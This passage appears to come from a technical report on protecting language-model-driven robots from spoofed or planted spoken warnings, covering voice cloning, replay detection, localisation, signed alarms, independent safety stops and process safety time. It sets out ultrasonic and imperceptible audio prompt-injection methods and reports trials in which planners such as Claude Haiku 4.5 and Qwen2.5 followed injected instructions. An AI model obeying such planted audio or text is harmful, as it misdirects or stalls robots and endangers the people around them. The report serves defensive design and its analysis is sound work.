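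All of these figures concern impostors whose voices happen to differ from the real speaker's, but an attacker can imitate that speaker. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a verifier that accepted the wrong human only 0.01% of the time, and voices from three cloning systems passed it at high rates. The cloning took 10 to 30 minutes of the target's speech and under two hours on one consumer graphics card. Newer systems need only seconds of speech. An attacker who has a recording of the foreman shouting "stop" can replay it instead of cloning the voice.

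### Detecting synthetic and replayed speech

A detector searches a clip for traces left by a speech generator or a loudspeaker. The best detectors are very good on digital files. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites leaderboard equal error rates of 0.38% to 0.79% on ASVspoof 5, a standard set of fakes, although the leaderboard does not document which part of the set it uses.

A robot, however, never receives the digital file. It hears a loudspeaker across a room, and passing through the air removes many of the traces of synthesis. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played synthetic speech through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%, and retraining it with echoes from the same set-ups lowered the rate only to 11%. Adding plain noise to the files did little harm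 to detection, so the loudspeaker and the room seem to be responsible.

Müller and colleagues count speech as "genuine" if a human originally spoke it, even if it is a recording. They played recordings of real people through the same loudspeakers, and the detector passed about 98% of them, which counted as correct. For a robot this would be a failure, because a recording of a foreman saying "stop" could pass when he isn't saying it now.

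Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025), in *EchoFake*, built a test that counts both replayed human speech and synthetic speech as attacks, and a robot needs to detect both. A detector trained on an older collection without such replays had an equal error rate (EER) of 43%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Training on replays reduced it to 11.9%. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, reached 3.05% on the same test by adding features sensitive to the distortions of loudspeakers and microphones.

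That is rapid progress, and at 3% the check starts to look useful, but the figure depends on familiar conditions. In a second test, on replayed synthetic speech in Chinese, He and colleagues' detector recognised 97% of the clips when only the speech generator was new to the detector, 83% when only the devices were new, and 74% when both were. An attacker chooses the generator and the loudspeaker, so 74% is the relevant figure. In both collections, the microphone was within half a metre of the loudspeaker, while a robot may have to judge a shout from across the aisle.

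Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that this gap will not close, because each new device, room and generator multiplies the combinations a detector has to learn, and security depends on the worst combination, not the average. They would use detection only as a supporting signal in high-stakes decisions. The results from He and colleagues show that average performance can improve quickly, but they don't refute the argument about the worst case.

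A perfect replay detector would reject some genuine warnings. A building's evacuation message comes from a loudspeaker and may well be a recording, so the detector would reject it. It would probably also reject a supervisor's call over a radio.

### Locating the sound

With two or more microphones, a robot can estimate where a sound came from. If the microphones are a distance d apart and the sound arrives at an angle θ from straight ahead, it reaches one of them later than the other by

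delay = d × sin θ ÷ c

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. For microphones 25 centimetres apart, a sound 15 degrees off centre arrives 0.19 milliseconds later at the farther one. Real systems combine many such differences and have to cope with echoes, which arrive from the wrong direction.

*MASSLOC* (2025) located small tags that emit sounds designed for the purpose, with median errors of 0.5 and 1.3 degrees on its two microphone arrays. Speech beside machinery is harder to locate. *Lend me an Ear* (2026) put microphones on a robot arm and mixed speech with the noise of drills, engines and pumps. It used a tolerance of 15 degrees, enough for the arm to turn and find a face. At two metres, 15 degrees is an error of about half a metre, so a loudspeaker on a shelf beside a worker's head would fall within the tolerance.

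The direction of a voice alone does not show that a person is there. In the tests for *Sound Source Localization for Human-Robot Interaction in Outdoor Environments* (2025), the robot had to locate a loudspeaker that played the spoken commands. The natural remedy is to add a camera. *Initiation of Interaction Detection Framework using a Nonverbal Cue for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) combines the direction of the voice with a camera that tracks people to work out where the person speaking is standing.

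A stricter version matches the sound to a moving face. The system in *Beyond Visible Speakers* (Wang and Van hamme, 2026) scores 96.8% on a standard test of this, where 100% would mean ranking every speaking face above every silent one. Wang and Van hamme note that the match becomes unreliable in crowds and when the camera cannot see the speaker. For unseen speakers, their system compares the voice with an enrolled sample, which brings back the errors of speaker verification and does not work for a visitor who has not enrolled.

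An attacker can defeat the location check by putting a loudspeaker next to somebody, or the face check by mouthing along to a recording. The checks can also reject real warnings from people who are behind a rack, around a corner or wearing a respirator.

### Sounds that reach the model and not the people

Staff can notice a false warning and restart the robot only if they can hear the warning. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu and colleagues played hidden commands while a user was talking to a phone assistant, and some of their methods used sound above the range of human hearing.

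The ultrasonic method exploits a flaw in the microphone. The attacker takes a recorded voice x(t) and uses it to vary the strength of a tone at a frequency f above 20 kilohertz:

s(t) = [1 + m × x(t)] × cos(2πft)

Here m sets how strongly the voice varies the tone. People hear nothing, but a real microphone is not perfectly linear, and its output includes a small amount of s(t) squared. Squaring the signal gives a part at twice the original frequency, which the electronics filter out, and a part at ordinary frequencies:

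½ + m × x(t) + ½ × m² × x(t)²

The middle term is the voice. It now exists in the electrical signal although it never existed as audible sound in the room.

Across 11 models, Liu and colleagues' ultrasonic commands succeeded in 82% of trials on average, commands in a foreign language in 72%, and whispers in 6%. They also tried the attacks on a commercial phone with 20 volunteers, who did not know when an attack would come. The inaudible commands worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. Success depended on distance and angle. At half a metre, the average across methods fell from 69% with the source directly in front of the phone to 28% with it at right angles.

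Another approach hides the command inside ordinary audio. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered clips of speech, music and other sounds so that the changes resembled a room's natural echo. In tests covering 13 models, average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the intended misbehaviour. One was "auditory blindness", in which the model stops responding to audio. In a robot, this would hide a real warning, which is worse than planting a false one.

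Chen and colleagues needed the internal details of the target model or a closely related one. In their main tests they supplied the audio as files, and they did not show that the hidden commands still work when played across a warehouse. Neither group tested robots or safety warnings. But the ultrasonic attack acts on the microphone, so a robot that transcribes speech is also vulnerable. Steinberg and Gal cite earlier experiments in which this attack succeeded against voice assistants more than 95% of the time under controlled conditions.

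Liu and colleagues built a defence that needs no enrolled voices. It separates overlapping voices, compares them, and blocks the command if a second, different voice is saying something meaningful. This cut the success rate of the ultrasonic attack from 82% to 34%, and of another high-frequency attack from 71% to 2%. The defence raised false alarms in at most 1.5% of harmless trials with background noise from streets, buses and parks, but in 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking.

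The defence suits a phone, where only the user should be giving orders. On a robot, it would do harm by working as designed, because a bystander who shouts "Behind you!" while the operator is speaking is a second, different voice saying something meaningful.

Checking the sound doesn't help if the attacker intervenes after the microphone. Steinberg and Gal consider a compromised online transcription service the most scalable attack, because one service may transcribe speech for a whole fleet. The false warning would then appear in every robot's transcript without anyone making a sound. A robot that transcribes speech on its own computer avoids this risk.

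### A signed message beside the siren

A machine that raises alarms, such as a fire panel, can sound a siren for people and send the robots a digital message at the same time. The message might identify the panel, the type of alarm, the aisle and the time, and include a counter that rises by one with each message.

The panel signs the message with a private key. Each robot holds the matching public key, which can only check signatures, so a thief who takes a robot apart does not learn how to forge alarms. The keyed codes used on industrial networks do a similar job with a secret that both ends share. The robot rejects any message whose signature does not match or whose counter it has already seen. This rules out a recording of yesterday's alarm, which repeats an old counter, and a recording of the siren, which has no signature.

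With a secure digital signature scheme, an attacker has a negligible chance of guessing a valid signature, so signed warnings have no real counterpart to the error rates of voice checks. Attackers look for ways around the signature instead. They can steal the panel's key, take over the panel, set off its smoke detector or jam the network. If the panel regularly sent signed "no alarm" messages, their absence would at least reveal the jamming.

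Dorzhiev's simulated robot halted in response to fake range readings, and it had no signatures to check. The Robot Operating System has an optional security layer that authenticates such messages, but Dorzhiev notes that it is off by default and most users leave it off. Turning it on should block an outsider's forgeries, but it would not stop a compromised program that already had valid credentials. Dorzhiev calls turning it on a straightforward mitigation but did not test it.

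The building's owner has to install compatible equipment and look after the keys. Staff and visitors lose nothing, because the siren still sounds. This seems by far the best value of the techniques considered here, but it covers only hazards for which somebody has installed a detector, which excludes a leaning rack, for example.

### The stranger who is right

Authenticating speakers can make a robot ignore a true warning. Suppose a delivery driver on a first visit to the building sees a rack start to lean and shouts at the robot to stop. The driver has no enrolled voice and no key to authenticate the warning, so a speaker check that works correctly will reject it, and a more accurate check will reject it more reliably.

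Factories solved a version of this problem with the emergency-stop button. It needs no password because whoever presses it must be standing at the one machine it stops. Other people can see who presses it, and it stays down afterwards, so staff can find out where the stop came from. These features don't prove that there was a hazard, but they make it inconvenient to raise a false alarm, and factories evidently consider that enough.

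A voice might show presence in the same way if the robot checked that the sound came from the driver's direction, that a camera showed somebody there with moving lips, and that the sound had no trace of a loudspeaker. Radar could add more direct evidence. *VoxAnchor* (2026) uses radar to measure throat vibration and compares it with the voice. It distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones with an equal error rate of 1.7%. These checks all aim to show that a living person is speaking nearby, whoever it is.

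The checks lose genuine warnings when a robot insists on all of them. If each of three checks wrongly rejects one real shout in 20, and they fail independently, the robot ignores

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of real shouts, or one in seven. (The one in 20 is an invented figure.) The failures would not be independent, either. A driver standing behind a pallet is out of sight of the camera and probably of the radar as well. And the driver behind the pallet may be the only one who can see the rack.

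So sound can supply some evidence that a person is present, but with gaps that a button does not have. A voice matched to a face and throat is good evidence that somebody is there, but an unmatched voice is weaker evidence that nobody is, since it may come from an attacker's loudspeaker or from a person the sensors cannot see. How the robot should respond to a voice it cannot verify depends on its other means of stopping.

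Even where the presence check works, it would restore only the limits of a button, which someone has to be there to press. It would stop an attacker from hiding a loudspeaker behind a shelf and leaving, but an attacker could still stand in front of the robot and lie, passing every check without spoofing any of them.

### How much a verified source is worth

The same limit applies to people whom the robot knows. Suppose the foreman is right about nine warnings in ten, and that half of all the warnings in what sounds like the foreman's voice come from impostors and are false. (These figures are invented too.) For a warning that the voice check accepts,

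P(hazard) = P(the foreman spoke) × 0.9

At the half-second EER of 31%, the probability that the foreman spoke is 69%, so the probability of a hazard is 62%. The hazard probability rises to 86% at the three-second EER of 4.7%, and to 90% with a perfect check. Better authentication cannot raise it above 90%, because the foreman may be mistaken. A fire panel has a similar limit, since steam can set off a smoke detector.

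Authentication identifies the source of a warning, so the robot can weigh the warning by how reliable that source has been. It does not establish whether the warning is true. If someone shouts that a motor is overheating, a temperature sensor on the motor's casing can check this regardless of who gave the warning.

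## How can a robot's safety stop be made independent of the planner?

To work as a trip, a temperature sensor on a motor's casing has to stop the motor even while the planner is still issuing commands to move. The sensor does little good if only the planner reads it. Factory robots already have stops that work independently, so the design can start from them.

### The stops a factory robot already has

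ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. The newest edition dates from February 2025, and in September 2026 the European Union added it to the standards manufacturers can follow to show that a machine meets the law. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the required safety functions with a default grade for each. The grade is either a performance level (PL) from a to e, with e the most reliable, or a SIL grade like those used in process plants.

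| Function | What it does | Default grade |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends every hazardous function of the machine | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that a protective device guards | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. That is roughly one every 100 to 1,000 years of continuous running.

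A person triggers the emergency stop, usually with a button, while a device such as a laser scanner triggers the protective stop. The protective stop has the stricter default, probably because even a well-built button can't help until somebody notices the hazard. Process plants distinguish alarms from trips in much the same way. The new edition also requires a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, partly so that people don't use the emergency stop for routine work. The robot should come to rest without dropping its load.

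A scanner measures the distance to objects around it. If somebody steps in front of the robot arm and a leg enters a zone that an engineer has set, the scanner switches off its output signal. When the safety controller loses that signal, it disables the motor drives. The planner may go on sending commands, but the drives can no longer turn them into torque. A cut cable also interrupts the signal and disables the drives, as in a process plant that trips when the current fails.

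None of this involves the planner, and it works equally well whether a language model or a fixed program is in charge. But many robots that take spoken orders fall partly or wholly outside the standard. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part that covers the robot itself, is for workplaces that exclude the public. It doesn't cover service robots, consumer products, or the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a moving platform. Steinberg and Gal's simulated household robot would be outside it, and a warehouse robot's driving needs a different standard.

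### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Disabling the drives works as a safety stop for an arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes hold it up. *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety*, an online compendium, lists the three stop categories that engineers use. The last two columns of the table are inferred from the mechanics.

| Category | What happens | Arm bolted to the floor | Walking humanoid |
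|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Brakes hold it | Falls |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then power off | Stops, then brakes hold it | Has to reach a stable posture first |
| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | Holds its position | Keeps balancing on the spot |

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article from an industry supplier, warns that a humanoid's fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A stop that makes the arm sag or the gripper open could also drop a load on somebody's foot.

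Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, has both kinds of stop in software. The company's *E-Stop Service* describes one that cuts motor power immediately and one that has the robot try to halt and sit down first. In *Robot Services*, the company warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop, and it encourages programmers to use the gentler stop where possible. A physical button at the back of the robot also cuts the power, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*.

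Spot's software stop cuts power to the motors unless an outside program replies correctly in time. The robot sends the program a number, and the program must return it with every bit inverted. This detects a crashed program or a lost radio link, but it doesn't identify the program that replied, because any program can invert bits. Since version 3.3 of the software, Spot can run without this stop, so a buyer should check that it is turned on.

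Agility Robotics sells Digit, a humanoid robot, for warehouse and factory work. Digit's third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. In March 2025 the company announced a category 1 stop, a safety PLC, a stop button on the robot and a safety protocol for its internal network. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety PLC's functions are rated PL d, the default for a protective stop. That rating covers the decision to stop, but not how the legs carry it out.

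A category 1 stop on a balancing robot therefore depends on some of the robot's own software, because something has to keep it upright while it slows down. That software need not include the planner. A fixed balance controller can bring the robot to a crouch without information about its task or what anyone has said. The safety controller can trigger the crouch and cut the power if the robot has not crouched within a set time. The robot may then fall, but that is probably better than letting it keep walking out of control.

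ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is a committee draft for machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard may not appear until 2028. Keeping people at a distance is also harder with a humanoid. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, then at Agility, points out that mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, while a humanoid's value lies in touching things. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that Agility had a prototype for close work with people by late 2025 and was aiming to sell it in early 2027.

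Robots already need a safety stop separate from the planner. At the GEEKCon security event in 2025, researchers took over a humanoid robot by speaking to it.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Software engineers call a general form of this arrangement Simplex. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes its three parts. A complex controller runs the machine in normal operation, and nobody has to prove it correct. A safety controller is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the machine's physical state and hands control to the safety controller when the machine is at risk of crossing a safety limit.

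The test machine for Simplex was an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only while a controller keeps correcting it. Switching everything off would let the rod fall, so the safety controller has to balance it too, though it may do so less smoothly. It can recover the rod only up to a certain angle, so the decision module must switch to it before the rod leans further. A plant's trip usually leads to a state that needs no further control, such as a closed valve. Simplex also suits machines that have no such state, like a legged robot.

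Early versions ran all three parts on one computer, so an operating system fault could disable them all at once. Later versions moved the safety controller and decision module to separate hardware. Mohan and colleagues also used this hardware to guard against malware. Their decision module timed the complex controller's program and could detect a change of 0.6 microseconds, a sign that someone had added code. This check requires a program that takes almost the same time on every run, so it wouldn't work for a language model, whose answers vary in length. The hand-over to the safety controller would still work.

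When the planner is the complex controller, Simplex works well against hazards that the planner misses but the decision module's sensors can detect. It does not correct false stops, because a robot that stands still in response to a planted warning is in a safe physical state, and the decision module therefore does not intervene.

### Gates between the planner and the motors

A robot can move safely and still do something foolish. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for two checks outside the model. A decision gate examines the plan and can reject it or ask the user to clarify. An action gate limits the motor commands, for example by slowing the arm or changing its path. The planner must not be able to bypass either gate.

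Their example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot mid-movement, still holding the pan. In their design, the robot widens its clearance from 0.3 to 1.0 metres, slows down, and puts the pan somewhere farther away. This supports letting the two gates share information, and is also a good reason not to assume that stopping is always safe.

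Kim and colleagues concede that the gates may be less independent than they look. If the decision gate uses a language model, that model may have learned from the same data as the planner and make the same mistakes. A second model that reads the same transcript of a spoken warning also adds no new evidence about the hazard.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a layer of this kind in simulation. Over 1,000 trials it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It was less effective when conditions changed after an action had started. The robot then continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases with the layer, and in every case without it. Expressed as the risk reduction factors that plants use, these results are about 26 and 4.5. The comparison is rough because the simulator's mix of cases differs from a plant's, but the second figure is below the factor of 10 that a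 plant can claim for an operator.

Adding more gates doesn't multiply the protection as a plant's layers do. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, divide the checks by when the necessary information becomes available. One gate checks the plan against the user's intent before the robot looks around, another checks that the surroundings are suitable, and a third checks the motion as it happens. Each catches a different kind of error, so a failure of any one can let harm through. If each does its job 99% of the time, the most that these figures guarantee for all three together is

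0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97%

Here the failure rates add up instead of multiplying.

### A mission with a signature

Suppose a sign in a hospital corridor reads "Station 101 is closed" and redirects all deliveries to Station 103. A robot that obeys the sign would pass a safety check, because it stays within the speed limit and hits nobody, but it takes the medicine to the wrong nurses. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) built a gate for this kind of error in *AuthGuard-R*.

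An operator first states the task in ordinary words. Software turns the request into a list of fields, including the robot's identity, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator checks the list and signs it with a private key. The signed list, called the mission, also contains a number that the system accepts only once, so nobody can reuse an old mission.

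Each piece of information also carries a provenance label, as in Xiao's experiment, but here the labels decide what a source may change:

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change a mission |
| Supervisor | Approve high-risk actions |
| Trusted sensors | Update the robot's state, such as its position |
| Camera text, speech and documents | Describe the surroundings |
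| Planner | Propose actions |

When the planner proposes an action, software translates it into the same standard fields, and the authorisation gate compares them with the mission. Every check must pass. A separate safety gate examines the physical risk, and the robot moves only if

authorised = yes and safe = yes

The sign in the corridor can still cause the planner to propose Station 103, but the gate rejects the proposal because the signed field contains 101. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission.

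Chepuri and Srivastava tried this with two planners and six kinds of unauthorised change, such as a different destination, the wrong object or a forbidden area. They put a false instruction into the planner's input as camera text, an audio transcript or a printed note. In half the trials, the wording came from fixed templates that grew more insistent over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the model read the planner's reply and rewrote the attack.

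| Planner | Wording | Planner followed it | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners followed 109 of the 240 injected changes, and the gate rejected all 109. The best argument for the design is that the number of changes followed differed several-fold between planners, while the gate rejected every one regardless of the planner. Even the more resistant planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted a substituted object in all ten trials with fixed wording.

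A perfect score means less for this gate than for a detector whose output is an estimate, because the gate compares fields with a list and should reject every mismatch. The trials mostly show that the code does so. Writing the right list is harder. In an early run, the mission allowed a return to base without requiring a low battery, so the gate accepted an action that its designers had meant to forbid. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action on replay.

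The evidence that the gate doesn't block ordinary work is weak. It accepted all seven harmless actions in the test, but a gate that wrongly rejects a third of harmless actions would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all seven. The test also covered only symbolic actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call their results preliminary and have not yet connected the gate to a full simulator or a working robot.

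Gates can't fully protect a robot from being stalled by false warnings, and more testing would not change that. Chepuri and Srivastava list stopping or stalling a robot as a threat, but it isn't among the six changes they tried on the planners. They also suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, including a stop, so a stop prompted by a false shout could pass both gates. They propose narrow conditions on these actions, and a condition could require a sensor to confirm the hazard. But a gate can only block actions, so even if it blocks the stop, the robot can still stall if the planner acknowledges the message and proposes nothing, as Qwen3-VL often did in Steinberg and Gal's simulation.

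### Who may send commands inside the robot

A gate is useless if the planner's program can send commands straight to the motors. In ROS 2, any program on the network can by default send messages on any channel, but an optional security layer can restrict each program to certain channels. The planner might then have permission to send proposals to the gate and read the robot's status, but not to command a motor, reset a stop or change a limit.

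Chepuri and Srivastava would put their gate between the planner and the program that carries out actions. They warn against letting the controller run the planner's command unchecked because the gate has crashed. If the gate fails, ordinary work should stop.

The safety controller is better kept off the network, with its own wires to the scanner, the stop button and the motor drives. Network access control should be the second line of defence, since the software that enforces it can have faults. The safety controller can still report its status to the planner and accept a few requests under fixed rules, as a plant's safety system does with the process controller.

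Husarion's wheeled ROS robots have part of this arrangement. *Lynx EMU* describes a separate emergency unit that immediately stops the motor drivers if it loses the main computer's signal. A physical switch determines whether ROS commands can change the state of the stop. With the switch on, software can trigger the stop, which is useful for remote work but also lets a compromised program halt the robot. A careful designer would restrict which programs can request or clear a stop, and would allow more of them to request one than to clear one.

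Researchers have paid too little attention to middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 attacks and 61 defences recorded up to August 2026 and found that middleware was among the less explored areas. The attacks clustered around perception and the interfaces through which models issue actions, while the defences clustered around actions and motion already under way.

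### Six signals in one warehouse

The example here is a one-armed wheeled robot that carries boxes between racks and a conveyor. Without power, it stays upright and brakes hold its arm. Six kinds of signal might indicate that it should stop. The design below gives each signal only as much authority over the robot as its evidence justifies.

| Signal | What acts on it | What it may cause | How work resumes |
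|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button | Safety controller | Full stop | Somebody releases the button and restarts the robot |
| Laser scanner | Safety controller | Low speed in an outer zone, protective stop in an inner one | The zone is clear |
| Motor temperature | Safety controller | At a first limit, put the load down; at a higher one, cut power | A technician resets it |
| Signed fire alarm | Signature check, then a fixed routine | Put the load down, clear the aisle and park | A signed all-clear |
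| Known voice | Voice check, then a limiter | 30-second pause, at most once in 10 minutes, and a message to staff | Automatically |
| Unknown voice | Limiter | 5-second pause, at most once in 10 minutes, and a message to staff | Automatically |

The first three signals never pass through the planner. A computer must check the fire alarm's signature, but a fixed routine can then move the robot out of the way. Spoken instructions cannot clear a stop, raise a speed limit or switch off a sensor.

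The limiter is a clock and a counter outside the planner. A simple word detector asks it for a pause, and the limiter grants the request if enough time has passed since the last one. During a pause the motors keep their power, so the robot holds its load. The most that an unknown voice can cost is

5 seconds ÷ 600 seconds = 0.83%

of working time. Over an eight-hour shift, that is 48 pauses and four minutes. The calculation leaves out the time the robot needs to slow down and pick up speed again. To keep the loss below 1%, the whole interruption has to last less than six seconds. If it takes ten, the loss doubles to 1.7%, which most warehouses could probably live with.

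A recognized voice gets more time than an unknown one, but no extra powers, because checking a half-second shout gives only weak evidence of who spoke. An attacker with a clone of the foreman's voice could take up 30 seconds in every 600, which is 5% of working time, or 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Warehouse operators who find this too much can give every voice the same five seconds.

These limits apply to each robot separately. A loudspeaker in a busy aisle could pause 20 robots at once, and a queue at the conveyor might take more than five seconds to clear.

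### The second warning

A pause gives the robot's sensors and the people nearby a moment to act. If they don't, the robot starts moving again after five seconds, even if the first warning was true. A second true warning in the same ten minutes causes no pause.

How often this happens depends on how many warnings there are. If they arrive at random at an average rate λ and the limiter is closed for a time T after each pause begins, the share that it turns away is

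λT ÷ (1 + λT)

If T is ten minutes, this is 1.6% with one warning every ten hours and 14% with one every hour. The figure would be worse for real warnings because they come in clusters, as when a rack begins to lean and several people keep shouting.

An attacker can do much more damage by playing "stop" through a loudspeaker every ten minutes. This uses up each pause as soon as it becomes available, so the limiter blocks further pauses for 595 of every 600 seconds. A genuine warning at a random moment then has a 99% chance of being ignored. The limit caps the disruption from false stops but gives an attacker an easy way to block real warnings.

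The design is acceptable only if no serious hazard is covered by the voice channel alone. Someone therefore has to list the hazards that people in this warehouse might shout about and find another safeguard for each.

| What people might shout about | What has to cover it |
|---|---|
| A hand near the arm | Scanner, or a limit on the arm's force |
| An overheating motor | Temperature sensor |
| Smoke | Smoke detector with a signed alarm |
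| Somebody hidden behind a pallet | Scanner fixed at the end of the aisle, or low speed at blind corners |
| A leaning rack | Tilt sensor on the rack, or a stop button within reach |

The first three are ordinary equipment. The last two cost more, because the sensors belong to the building and somebody has to connect them to every robot. A stop button is cheaper than a tilt sensor on every rack, but it protects only people who can reach it in time.

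The second warning can still go to a person. If a supervisor can listen to the last few seconds of sound, look through the robot's camera and press a remote stop, the warning becomes an alarm in the sense used in process plants. The supervisor may recognize the driver's voice or see the rack. But a supervisor who receives 48 false warnings a shift will probably stop checking them.

If further warnings slowed the robot to 250 millimetres per second instead of pausing it, an attacker could still hold it at that speed all day. A robot that normally drives at 1.5 metres per second would lose five-sixths of its speed.

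### Two goals that are easy to confuse

Engineers can already build a stop that the planner can't block, even if the planner isn't trustworthy. The stop needs a sensor that the planner doesn't control, a safety controller that the planner can't reprogram, and a direct way to stop the motors. A balancing robot also needs a balance controller that works without the planner.

Keeping false audio from influencing the planner is a separate goal, and it can't be met as long as the planner reads the text. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that, if the labels work correctly, an untrusted source can't change a protected field such as the destination. They also say that the same text may still affect what the planner proposes. False audio can therefore still influence the robot's behaviour within the mission, including whether it proceeds with the job.

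This also undermines the pause calculation, since the 0.83% depends on audio stopping the robot only through the limiter. If the planner also reads "gas leak", it can keep the robot still indefinitely, and the limiter can't prevent that.

A transcript filter like Dorzhiev's would not prevent this, since a false report of a gas leak can be worded exactly like a true one. A more promising arrangement is to run two copies of the planner. One chooses the robot's actions from the mission, the camera and the sensors, and never receives audio text. The other reads the audio text and may only request a pause from the limiter or send a message to a person. The first copy must not receive the second's notes, or the false warning will reach it through them. This proposal is untested and would roughly double the cost of running the model.

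It would also remove much of what makes a talking robot attractive, because an operator could no longer redirect it with a passing remark. The robot would have to turn the request into a mission and wait for someone to sign it, perhaps by tapping a phone. A hospital would probably accept that for deliveries of medicine. In a home, where the owner wants the bottle from the other counter, people may well prefer a robot that listens and sometimes stops unnecessarily, as long as its safety stop works without the planner.

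## How fast must each path respond?

A safety stop that works without the planner still has to finish before anyone gets hurt. Process engineers call the time available the "process safety time". It runs from the first failure in the process or its controller to the accident that would follow if the safety system did nothing.

### When the clock starts

*Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) describes a case at a British refinery that cools very hot steam by spraying water into it. If the water fails, the steam heats an older pipe downstream whose limit is 280°C, so a trip closes an 18-inch valve to cut off the steam. In the simulation in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), the magazine that carried the article, a total loss of water brings the steam to the trip setting of 400°C after 3 minutes 47 seconds and the pipe wall to its limit after 5 minutes 6 seconds.

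process safety time = time to trip + time available to respond

5 min 6 s = 3 min 47 s + 1 min 19 s

The safety system can use only the last 1 minute 19 seconds, because it does nothing until the steam reaches the trip setting. A lower setting would start it sooner but cause more false trips. Gould's design therefore adds a second trip at 280°C that waits five minutes before acting. If only part of the spray water fails, the process controller has those five minutes to recover, and if it doesn't recover, the safety system still has 1 minute 12 seconds to close the valve. The delay avoids some false trips without missing the hazard, but only because a thick pipe warms slowly.

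Engineers start the clock at different moments. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts it at the trip point, since nobody may know when the original fault began. In Gould's case, a 60-second trip would have about four minutes to spare by the first definition and 19 seconds by Dearden's. Kenexis reports that the committee behind IEC 61511 is dropping the term because people have misused it so much. The replacement, "maximum equipment response time", covers only what the equipment has to achieve.

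### Sensor, logic, network and valve

Typical figures in PTQ give this budget for the steam trip:

| Part | Time |
|---|---|
| Temperature sensor in a metal sleeve | 5–40 s |
| Signal transmission | 0.5 s |
| Logic solver | 0.5–1.5 s |
| 18-inch valve driven by compressed air | 9–18 s |
| Total | 15–60 s |

The valve is often the slowest part of a trip. PTQ allows 0.5 to 1 second per inch of diameter for a valve driven by compressed air, and twice that for a hydraulic one. Here the sensor can be slower still, because heat has to pass through its protective sleeve.

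The pressure vessel from the earlier sections has no such sleeve. If we assume, for illustration, a 6-inch air-driven valve and a transmitter that takes one second to respond, the vessel's trip takes about 5 to 9 seconds, and the valve takes up roughly two-thirds of that time.

A nine-second safety trip can be too slow. *Process Safety Time (PST)* (Soponpalarom, 2026) gives two estimates of the time available for each of two gas vessels at Chevron Thailand. Dividing the gas a vessel can still take by the fastest net inflow gives 5.5 seconds for the first vessel and 4.6 for the second. A dynamic simulation gives 15.3 and 6.0 seconds. A nine-second trip would therefore be fast enough only for the first vessel, and only by the simulation's estimate. Soponpalarom also reports several cases in which the safeguard needed more time than the process allowed, and warns that the original design assumptions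 may no longer hold.

Required times vary just as widely. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance gives one example in which a valve must close within 5 seconds, and another in which it is enough to cut a steam flow to a tenth within a minute. American offshore rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, allow 45 seconds for a well's surface valve to close and another two minutes after that for the valve further down the well.

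A safeguard that responds too slowly may be useless, even if it is independent. The same Indian guidance warns against pairing a pressure trip with a level trip to prevent overpressure, because the pressure may pass its limit before the level sensor detects anything. When engineers multiply the layers' tenfold reductions together, they assume that every layer finishes in time.

Valves also get slower as they age. A common rule says that the response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden treats this margin as an allowance for ageing:

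response time after n years = response time when new × e^(G × n)

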